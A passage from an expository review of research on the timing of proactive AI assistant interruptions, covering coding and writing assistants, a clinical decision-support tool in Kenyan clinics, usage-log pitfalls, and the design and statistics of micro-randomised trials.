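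The gap between commits and declined edits is about 21 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 38 points. That interval assumes the offers were independent, but each developer received several, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The rates for commits and ambiguous instructions are too close to tell apart.

The developers in the pilot seem to have been right that a commit is a better moment to interrupt than the middle of a task. This is some evidence of predictive validity, since different developers later behaved as the advice implied. But no one could have predicted from the advice how often developers would open an offer, and they did not open nearly half of those made at the recommended moment.

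The rule for following up on declined edits did badly. The designers had reasoned that a developer who turns down an edit still needs something, and that a follow-up would save them from rewording the request. One participant said the follow-ups felt "like advertisement". Developers in the pilot had already said they often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved. Two participants saw value in the follow-ups, and one of them wanted the assistant to move to the chat without asking.

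Opening an offer shows only that a developer was willing to look at it. In the survey afterwards, 27 percent rated the suggestions as reliable and 47 percent felt comfortable accepting them, although 66 percent said they finished tasks faster. One developer complained that the reviews after commits presented summaries of the changes as suggestions. A commit can therefore be a good time to interrupt even when the assistant has nothing useful to offer.

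Kuo and colleagues also report that developers took 45 seconds on average to accept or copy a suggestion in chats that ProAIDE started, compared with 101 seconds in chats they started themselves. The researchers treat this as a sign of efficiency, but the two kinds of chat produced different kinds of suggestions. Example snippets, which take effort to adapt, made up 42 percent of suggestions in chats that developers started but only 15 percent in chats that ProAIDE started, where most of the others were patches ready to apply. The averages also leave out suggestions that developers read but never accepted or copied. To protect privacy, the researchers did not collect the code, so they could not check whether it improved.

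### Writers who set the timing themselves

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) let users write their own interruption rules. Sixteen employees of a large software company used an experimental text editor for a week to work on pieces they chose themselves. They could create "partners", each with a role such as finding evidence or challenging an argument.

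The user chose one or more triggers for each partner: a pause in typing, the end of a sentence, or the selection of text. The user also described when the partner should speak, such as when "my language is too casual". When a trigger occurred, a language model compared these descriptions with the draft and the last 15 seconds of typing. It could then bring up one or two partners, each as a small tag beside the text. Each tag faded after 15 seconds unless the user clicked it.

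Each of these settings records a judgement that users were asked to make about their own future work. Some participants pictured the finished piece and asked what expertise it would need, while others thought about where they usually got stuck. Participants switched on all three triggers for 31 of the 54 partners they created and relied on the descriptions to narrow the timing. The table shows how they responded.

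| Trigger | Offers | Ignored | Opened only | Asked the AI to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in typing | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Writers ignored 58 percent of the offers overall, and offers triggered by pauses did worst. Participants had allowed pauses to trigger 40 of their 54 partners, but, as in the Codellaborator study, a pause could also mean that the user was concentrating. Unlike the wizards in the story-writing study, the software had no view of the writer's face. Offers triggered by selected text did better, but they are weaker evidence about proactive timing because a writer who selects a passage has come close to asking for help with it.

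Even so, participants rated the help 7.9 out of 10 for timeliness and 8.1 for helpfulness, probably because they could easily ignore an unwanted tag and keep typing. They opened 42 percent of the offers. If every opened offer was wanted help with a benefit of 4, the offers did more good than harm as long as each ignored tag had a harm of less than about 2.9 on the same scale. An assistant with the same timing that blocked the page until the writer responded could easily exceed that limit.

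Participants used 35 of the 54 partners in only one session. Most people wrote different kinds of pieces during the week, so they may have dropped a partner simply because it didn't suit the next piece. A partner designed to bring up the Indian market, for example, is little use to someone writing about their family. Satisfaction rose by about a third of a point per session on a ten-point scale, perhaps because people got better at designing partners. Zhang and colleagues do not report how participants changed the timing of the partners they kept, which would have shown more directly where participants' first guesses about timing were wrong.

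Because participants had specified when a partner should speak, some noticed when it didn't. One recalled thinking, "That was a good time for one to like pop in." When an assistant's rule is hidden, users don't know when to expect it to speak, so they are less likely to notice when it misses a moment.

The week differed somewhat from ordinary use because the researchers paid participants, asked for at least four substantial sessions, and told them to keep confidential work out of the editor. People writing a difficult report for their manager might have been less patient with the tags.

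### How much timing matters

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier two-week study of 18 users in which timing accounted for 40 percent of the variance in whether people accepted an intervention. It adds that people accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they found appropriate.

The review attributes these findings to Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ComPeer*, but the paper's main text does not contain them. It describes a one-week experiment with 24 students, followed by a second week in which all of them used the same assistant. The researchers did not send identical messages at better and worse moments, and they did not measure how acceptance depended on timing. The same passage of the review also wrongly says that *Need Help?* and *Assistance or Disruption?* each had 24 participants. Designers should not rely on the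 40 percent figure unless somebody finds another source for it.

Liu, Karoui and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence that timing matters. While 32 people answered general knowledge questions, a system estimated from their mouse movements and skin conductance when they were struggling, and offered an explanation when the estimate passed a threshold. One version adjusted the threshold after each question based on the person's answer and their response to any help. The control versions adjusted it in the opposite direction or at random. Accuracy rose from 41 to 62 percent with the first version compared with the controls.

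However, adjusting the threshold changes both when and how often help appears. After a wrong answer without help, the first version became more likely to step in and the reversed version less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more frequent help. The experiment also took place in a laboratory, with electrodes on the participants' fingers.

ComPeer, the assistant in the misreported study, is a chat companion for stressed students that sends unprompted messages, for example to ask how an exam went. The researchers developed it with five experienced chatbot users and three psychology students, who first commented on sample dialogues and then tried working versions over two months. One user compared an early version, which sent a message every two hours, to a timer. A later version averaged 6.6 messages a day, and the testers found it tiring.

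The final version of ComPeer estimated the importance of each planned message and was more likely to send the important ones. It also paused for about three hours when a student had not replied. The 12 students who had ComPeer from the start received about 2.4 messages a day in the first week and rated them 5.2 out of 7 on average. The researchers could correct the frequency because their advisers had used the earlier versions as well as read sample dialogues.

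The other 12 students had the same chatbot without the unprompted messages. The students with ComPeer had more conversations with it and reported feeling increasingly relieved over the week. But stress fell in both groups, from about 24 to 20 on a 40-point scale with ComPeer and from about 24 to 17 with the other version, and the groups did not differ significantly.

### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

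*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for mistakes at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. If the tool doesn't interrupt when a clinician makes a mistake, the patient can come to harm.

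The assistant's first version, in 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. Since 2025 the assistant has checked every visit in the background. A green mark means it has found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, and the clinician can choose whether to open it. A red alert interrupts with a message the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

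Penda first considered running the check at what looks like a natural break between tasks, when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. After several attempts, the team decided to run the check whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moved to another. The best moment was therefore before the clinician had committed to a decision in front of the patient. Doctors in Boston may have had a similar difficulty when drug warnings appeared only as they were signing their orders.

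Testing also exposed a fault that a workshop probably would not have predicted. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert about an earlier step, the software treated the click as finishing the current step. It then checked the half-written notes, which could produce one red alert after another. The engineers changed the trigger so that acknowledging an alert no longer started a new check.

The team set the threshold for a red alert by giving the model written definitions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, triggered a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first the model also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues say these alerts were not unreasonable, but that acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians took notes. Penda made the rule more lenient. Its clinical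 experts could say what a complete history should contain, but the team needed live testing to learn how many reminders clinicians could work with.

Red alerts remained common, although the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study among clinicians who had the tool. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts. The clinicians may also have learned what to write down to avoid alerts, which would reduce interruptions without necessarily changing the care.

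The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Errors in taking the patient's history fell most, by 32 percent. But the raters worked from notes that the tool had prompted clinicians to complete, so better records may account for part of the improvement. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model, ran the study together.

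*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of whether AI Consult helped patients. Researchers from outside both organisations led the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other.

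After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult (95 percent confidence interval: 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the clinics contributed very unequal shares of the two groups. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group but 9 percent of those in the other group. The results are consistent with a modest benefit or none. Failures were rare, which left little room for improvement and made a small effect hard to detect.

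As in the earlier study, reviewers preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool and found their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate. But the two groups did not clearly differ in how well they prescribed antibiotics or managed high blood pressure.

Agweyu and colleagues also had an expert panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4 percent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent, and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel judged the clinician's choice of whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4 percent of cases.

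These clinicians heeded their alerts far more often than most of the doctors in the studies of hospital drug warnings, who overrode the majority. But patients did not clearly benefit, even though experts rated the alerts well and most clinicians complied at least partly. The alerts may mostly have corrected problems from which patients would have recovered anyway, or clinicians may have left out the parts of the advice that mattered.

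An average can also hide a rare but important success. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Her belief is plausible but impossible to check, because nobody can repeat the visit without the tool. One such case among thousands of visits for coughs and fevers would barely change the rate of treatment failure, though it could justify the interruption.

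Both studies compared AI Consult with no AI, so they tested the model's advice, the colour scheme and the compulsory red alerts together. To measure the effect of the interruption alone, Penda would have to give some clinicians the same advice behind a bell they could ignore.

### What usage logs cannot show

Researchers who study everyday use depend heavily on logs, and the most common entry is often an offer that the user ignored. The user may not have seen it, may have found it badly timed, or may have wanted it but not wanted to lose a thought. A writer might even glance at a tag labelled "Rebuttal Partner", think of a counterargument and keep typing, and the log would record this useful interruption as a failure. Designers who train an assistant to avoid offers that users ignore may therefore remove some that users valued.

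Replies are also ambiguous evidence that a message was welcome. Some students answered ComPeer's messages by asking it to write less often while they were busy. The software paused only when a message went unanswered, so it could still send the next one after such a request. Researchers who count logged replies as engagement would also count these requests as engagement.

Another problem is that annoyed users stop using the assistant, so a stable average can hide a loss of interest. Kuo and colleagues found that developers opened a similar share of ProAIDE's offers throughout, and concluded that the appeal of offers after commits did not wear off. But the number of computers on which developers were actively using ProAIDE fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth.

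Suppose that all 18 developers receive the same number of offers on the first day. Eight keen developers open 70 percent of theirs and the other ten open 38 percent, so the average is 52 percent. By the fifth day, the ten have stopped using the feature and the keen eight open only 52 percent. The average is unchanged, although every developer has lost interest or left. In the real study, some developers may have had other work on the fifth day, but the researchers could not check because the logs were anonymous and could not be linked to survey answers.

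Novelty can raise or lower the figures, because people may open early offers out of curiosity or ignore them until they learn what the assistant is good for. Over the first week, students' ratings of how hard ComPeer tried to help them out of difficulties fell by about 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale. One student said they had come to take its care for granted. After the two-week study, Liu, Zhao and colleagues left ComPeer running without telling the students whether to continue, and 16 of the 24 used it on at least two days of the following week. This is better evidence of acceptance than use during the study, when the researchers had asked for a conversation every day, but one extra week is short for a companion meant to build a relationship.

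The makers of consumer assistants, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, could answer some of these questions with data from much longer periods. They could follow everyone who started in a given month and report how many unprompted messages each person received, what they did with them, and when they reduced the frequency or stopped using the assistant. The number of accounts would not be enough, because it includes people who have silenced the assistant or forgotten about it. The companies could also ask people who turned the messages off which ones had annoyed them, since those people will not appear in the next month's log.

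## Trials that randomise single interruptions

Usage logs record what happened after an assistant spoke, but not what would have happened if it had stayed silent. A micro-randomised trial lets researchers compare the two. Each time the assistant could reasonably interrupt, software randomly chooses whether it interrupts or stays silent. Over several weeks, each person experiences both many times.

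Researchers developed this method for health apps that send prompts to people's phones. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues point out in *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015) that an ordinary randomised trial, which gives the app to some people and not to others, can show whether the app works as a whole but not when it should send a prompt. Theories of behaviour were little help either, because they rarely deal with timing in such detail.

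Randomisation matters because a perceptive assistant speaks at unusual moments, such as when a writer is stuck. If the story-writing study had randomly blocked half of the wizards' suggestions, the researchers could have compared stuck writers who received a suggestion with stuck writers who did not.

### HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app that works with a step-counting wristband and encourages inactive adults to walk. It suggests either a walk of a few minutes or a brief movement such as stretching, tailored to the time, the weather and the person's location. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) describe how the team tested these suggestions in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*.

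The team first considered making a random choice every minute, but settled on five times a day, from the morning commute to after dinner, because earlier data showed that people's step counts varied most around these times. Participants set the exact times themselves. Over 42 days, this gave 210 possible moments per person. At each one, the app suggested a walk with probability 0.3, a brief movement with probability 0.3, and otherwise sent nothing. The app made no random choice and sent nothing if the person seemed to be driving, was already walking, or had switched suggestions off for a few hours.

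The team had planned to send two suggestions a day. In pilot tests, people missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket, so the team raised the average to three. The trial therefore measured the effect of sending a suggestion, whether or not anyone saw it. If people missed a third of the suggestions and those had no effect, the average effect of the ones they saw was about one and a half times the measured effect.

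In data from 37 people, sending a suggestion increased the number of steps in the next 30 minutes by about 14 percent, or roughly 35 steps. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 1 percent decrease to a 31 percent increase, so the true effect could be zero on this evidence alone. There was clearer evidence that the effect shrank over time, from about 66 percent on the first day to 16 percent halfway through the study. The researchers fitted a straight line to this decline, which reaches zero after about four weeks, but the real decline may not have been linear.

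If HeartSteps had been as short as most Wizard of Oz studies, it would have measured only participants' enthusiasm on the first day, and the designers might have expected four times the benefit that remained three weeks later.

Qian and colleagues also examined whether location mattered. A suggestion to walk increased people's steps by about 53 percent when they were at home or at work, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers examined several such factors, so the result is weak grounds for a rule to suggest walks only at home or at work. They treat the finding as an early indication, and the team used location again in a second trial.

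### Testing a rule from a wizard or a workshop

The HeartSteps team looked for a rule in the results of its trial. A team that already has a rule from a wizard study or a workshop can test it with the same kind of trial. At every eligible moment, the software records whether the rule calls for an interruption, then decides at random whether to interrupt. If the rule is good, interrupting should help more at the moments when the rule called for it than at the moments when it didn't.

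Suppose a workshop has produced a rule for an assistant that helps programmers. The team tests the rule at 1,000 moments, 250 for each of the four combinations, and counts a moment as a success if the programmer's code passes its tests within 15 minutes.

| What the rule says | Success when interrupted | Success when left alone | Effect of interrupting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | 46% | 40% | +6 points |
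| Stay silent | 35% | 41% | −6 points |

The two effects differ by 6 − (−6), or 12 points, which measures how well the rule separates good moments from bad ones. A trial that did not sort moments by the rule would have missed this difference, because the average success rate is 40.5 percent with or without interruptions. An assistant that followed the rule would succeed 43.5 percent of the time, three points more than one that always interrupted or never did.

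To find out how much of the 12 points could be chance, the team calculates the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in the estimate:

√[(0.46 × 0.54 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.41 × 0.59) / 250] ≈ 0.062.

Even with 1,000 moments, the standard error is 6.2 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 24 points and the trial is inconclusive.

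The calculation also assumes that the moments are independent, but they come from a limited number of people. If 20 programmers contribute 50 moments each, and the true difference varies between them with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error rises to about 7.6 points and the interval widens to between −3 and 27. Even if the true difference were the same for every programmer, the team would need about 2,100 moments for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 12 points, and about 8,300 for a difference of 6 points.

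The typical wizard study is far smaller and has data for only one of the four cells. In the SpotMe study, the wizard intervened 70 times, and people took up the help 38 times. All 70 interventions fall in the cell where the judge wanted to interrupt and did so. If a coin toss had blocked half of them, there would have been 35 moments with an interruption and 35 without. With the success rates in the top row of the table, the standard error would be about 12 points, twice the size of the effect. The study would still have had no data on the moments when the wizard preferred silence.

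A large difference also does not prove that the rule makes people better off. Interrupting might lower success by 2 points when the rule would trigger an interruption and by 14 points when it would not. The difference would again be 12 points, but success would be highest if the assistant never interrupted. The team therefore also has to check that the effect in the top row is positive.

A similar design exists for health apps. In *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017), an algorithm labels each minute of a smoker's day as stressed or not, and the researchers assess the effect of reminders under both labels. A wizard could replace the algorithm. When the wizard pressed a key to interrupt, the software would decide at random whether to send the message. It would also pick some of the moments when the wizard had not pressed the key, and send messages at some of those. The wizard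 would need a message ready for these moments too, or the test would compare good messages with poor ones.

### How many people a trial needs

Micro-randomised trials need relatively few people because each person provides many comparisons. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that a six-week trial of HeartSteps would need 43 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, if people were available at half of the eligible moments. If they were available at 70 percent of those moments, the trial would need 33 people.

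Other trials need more participants. *A Flexible Micro-Randomized Trial Design and Sample Size Considerations* (2022) used data from students who received daily text messages about exercise, and estimated sample sizes of between 72 and 319 people, depending on assumptions such as how many kinds of message the researchers want to assess.

These figures are for the average effect of a prompt, and testing a rule requires more data. In the programmers' example, the standard error for the average effect of interrupting is 3.1 points, half the standard error for the difference between the two rows. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) provides sample sizes for outcomes that either happen or don't, but leaves the sizes needed to detect differences between situations to future work. A team can instead simulate its trial many times with plausible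 numbers and count how often the simulated trial detects the difference.

### Trials of learned timing and language models

*Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2021) also randomised the method used to time each health message. An app randomly chose whether to send the message at a time picked by a machine-learning model or at a random time. The models improved people's receptivity by up to 40 percent more than random timing did, and receptivity to messages timed by a model that kept learning rose during the study. This is good evidence that the learned timing made messages more acceptable. But both methods sent a message, so the comparison does not show whether people would have been better off without one.

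*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* describes a 2025 deployment that tested the timing of suggestions without randomising it. Programmers accepted 4.9 percent of a language model's suggestions when these appeared without a delay, 15.4 percent with a fixed delay, and 18.6 percent when the delay adapted to their behaviour. The increase from 4.9 percent is too large to be chance, but the three versions ran one after another, so the programmers' tasks or habits may have changed in between. The delay may also have removed suggestions that programmers would have rejected, without adding any that they wanted. The team could have had the assistant choose one of the three versions at random at each pause, and could have measured how quickly programmers finished their work.

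The best recent trial involving a language model was in psychotherapy training. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 graduate students who practised talking to simulated patients over five weeks. After each practice, the software randomly chose one of four review activities. Each had questions about either the whole session or particular replies, with or without AI feedback. Students rated what they learned at 5.9 out of 7 when they got AI feedback and questions about particular replies, and at 4.6 when they got questions about the whole session and no feedback.

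However, the students gave ratings after only 91 of the 171 practices. They scored lower on one measure of how well they asked questions in the practice that followed the activity they rated highest. Louie and colleagues suggest the students may have been trying out other approaches. The lower score could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested four skills.

The students started every practice themselves, so the trial tested what the software should do next, not whether it should interrupt. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) describes a 28-day study of an app that sent messages about exercise. The study randomised how the app wrote the messages, sometimes with a language model, but not when it sent them. Designers cannot learn from either study when a language-model assistant should speak or stay silent.

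A planned trial of Wysa, a mental health app with a chatbot, comes closer to testing written rules. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) describes a four-week study of people with chronic pain that will measure how often each rule's conditions occur and how people respond. The researchers will use these results and interviews to design a 12-week micro-randomised trial. One option is to randomise messages only when a rule's conditions occur. That would show whether the messages help at those moments, but not whether those moments are better than others for sending them.

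### When one interruption affects the next

A prompt can affect behaviour after the period the researchers are measuring. Klasnja and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores a lunchtime suggestion to walk to a salad bar, but remembers it the next day and goes. If the app sends no suggestion that day, the trial counts the walk as a success for not prompting and underestimates the effect of the earlier suggestion. Prompts can also annoy people until they ignore the next one.

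Qian and colleagues deal with this by stating exactly what the trial estimates. The effect of a prompt at time t in situation s is

E[Y(past, 1) − Y(past, 0) | available, s].

Here Y is the outcome, 1 means sending the prompt, 0 means staying silent, and "past" is the sequence of prompts the person has already received. E is the average over people and over the pasts that the trial's schedule produces. This difference is called a causal excursion effect because it compares two brief departures from the same schedule. The result therefore applies only to that schedule. A prompt may work well for people who receive one every other day and have no effect on people who receive four a day.

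This is a particular problem when testing a rule, because the trial has to interrupt people at moments the rule classifies as bad. After several of these interruptions, a programmer may start to dismiss the well-timed ones too, and the rule will look worse than it is. Teams can reduce the problem by interrupting at only a small share of the bad moments. If the rule classifies 100 of 1,000 moments as good, the assistant could speak at half of those and at one in 18 of the other 900. That makes 50 interruptions of each kind, or 100 in total, compared with 500 if it spoke at half of all the moments.

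A team can also randomise people instead of moments, giving some an assistant that follows the rule for the whole study and others an alternative. Qian and colleagues recommend this for comparing two finished rules. BariFit, a programme for people who have had weight-loss surgery, assigned each person for 120 days to one of two methods of setting daily step goals. This kind of comparison includes the effect of any annoyance that builds up, but it needs more people. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) offers a way to estimate the long-term effects of prompts using data from a micro-randomised trial.

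### What to measure after a silence

Uptake, the usual measure in wizard studies, doesn't work here because it exists only when the assistant makes an offer. These trials need an outcome that can be measured whether or not the assistant speaks. Asking people how things are going would interrupt them in the silent condition too. In *A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial* (2026), parents received seven text messages a day with a link to a questionnaire, whether they were randomly assigned advice about physical activity or the control condition. The trial can test the advice but not the effect of interrupting, because it interrupted parents in both conditions.

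HeartSteps avoided this by counting steps automatically, but the team still had to decide how long to count. It had planned on an hour but changed to 30 minutes. Over an hour, ordinary variation in walking might have hidden the effect of a brief movement, while five or even 15 minutes might not have given people time to act on a suggestion. Someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less later in the day, which a 30-minute count would miss.

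Whether a prompt appears to work can depend on which outcome is measured. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (2026), a trial in patients with high blood pressure, notifications increased app use but did not increase physical activity in the short term or reduce sodium intake. For a programming assistant, a better outcome than usage would be the time a programmer needs to finish the task, including time spent reading or dismissing messages.

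### Risk and consent

Randomising interruptions is too dangerous at some moments. HeartSteps never sent a suggestion to someone who might be driving, so the trial did not measure the effect of suggestions at those moments. Any rule based on the trial must therefore withhold suggestions then too. This can exclude harmless moments, since the app could not tell a driver from a passenger on a bus.

In other cases, staying silent is too dangerous. A hospital could not reasonably randomise whether to warn a doctor about a possibly fatal drug combination, but it could always give the warning and randomise whether it appears when the doctor selects the drug or when they sign the order. Very rare events would produce too few cases even for this design. Klasnja and colleagues give the example of manic episodes, which few participants would have during a study, and recommend conventional trials that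 compare groups of people.

Participants also have to agree to the experiment. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* reports that an ethics board approved the year-long second HeartSteps trial and that all participants gave informed consent. Researchers can explain at the start that chance will determine some of the prompts, without announcing each random choice, so they don't need the deception of a Wizard of Oz study. But if an assistant speaks aloud in a meeting, it interrupts everyone there, so its owner's consent is not enough.

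Participants should be able to silence the assistant, but annoyed users can then go missing from the trial's data, just as they do from usage logs. Klasnja and colleagues recommend recording when each person is available and studying what makes people unavailable.

### Rules that change during the trial

Many assistants learn from their users, so the rule for when to interrupt may change while researchers are testing it. In the second HeartSteps trial, an algorithm made suggestions less likely for a person when there was evidence that the suggestions were becoming less effective. This may spare people useless prompts, but it makes a simple comparison of moments with and without a suggestion misleading.

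Suppose an assistant has learned to interrupt mostly when people are doing well. At 100 good moments, people succeed 60 percent of the time whether or not it interrupts, and it interrupts at 80 of them. At 100 bad moments, people succeed 20 percent of the time either way, and it interrupts at 20 of them. People then succeed 52 percent of the time when it interrupts and 28 percent of the time when it stays silent, although the interruptions had no effect.

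Researchers can solve this by recording the probability of interrupting at every moment and giving more weight to the less likely choices. An interruption that had a probability of 0.2 counts five times, and one that had a probability of 0.8 counts 1.25 times. With these weights, the success rate in the example is 40 percent both with and without an interruption. The method fails if the algorithm learns to always interrupt or never interrupt in some situations, because there is then nothing to compare. Researchers therefore have to keep both choices possible at every moment they want to study.

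Weighting corrects the comparison, but the result is an average over all versions of the rule that ran during the trial. To validate one version, a team has to stop the learning, keep the same language model, and test that version on new moments.
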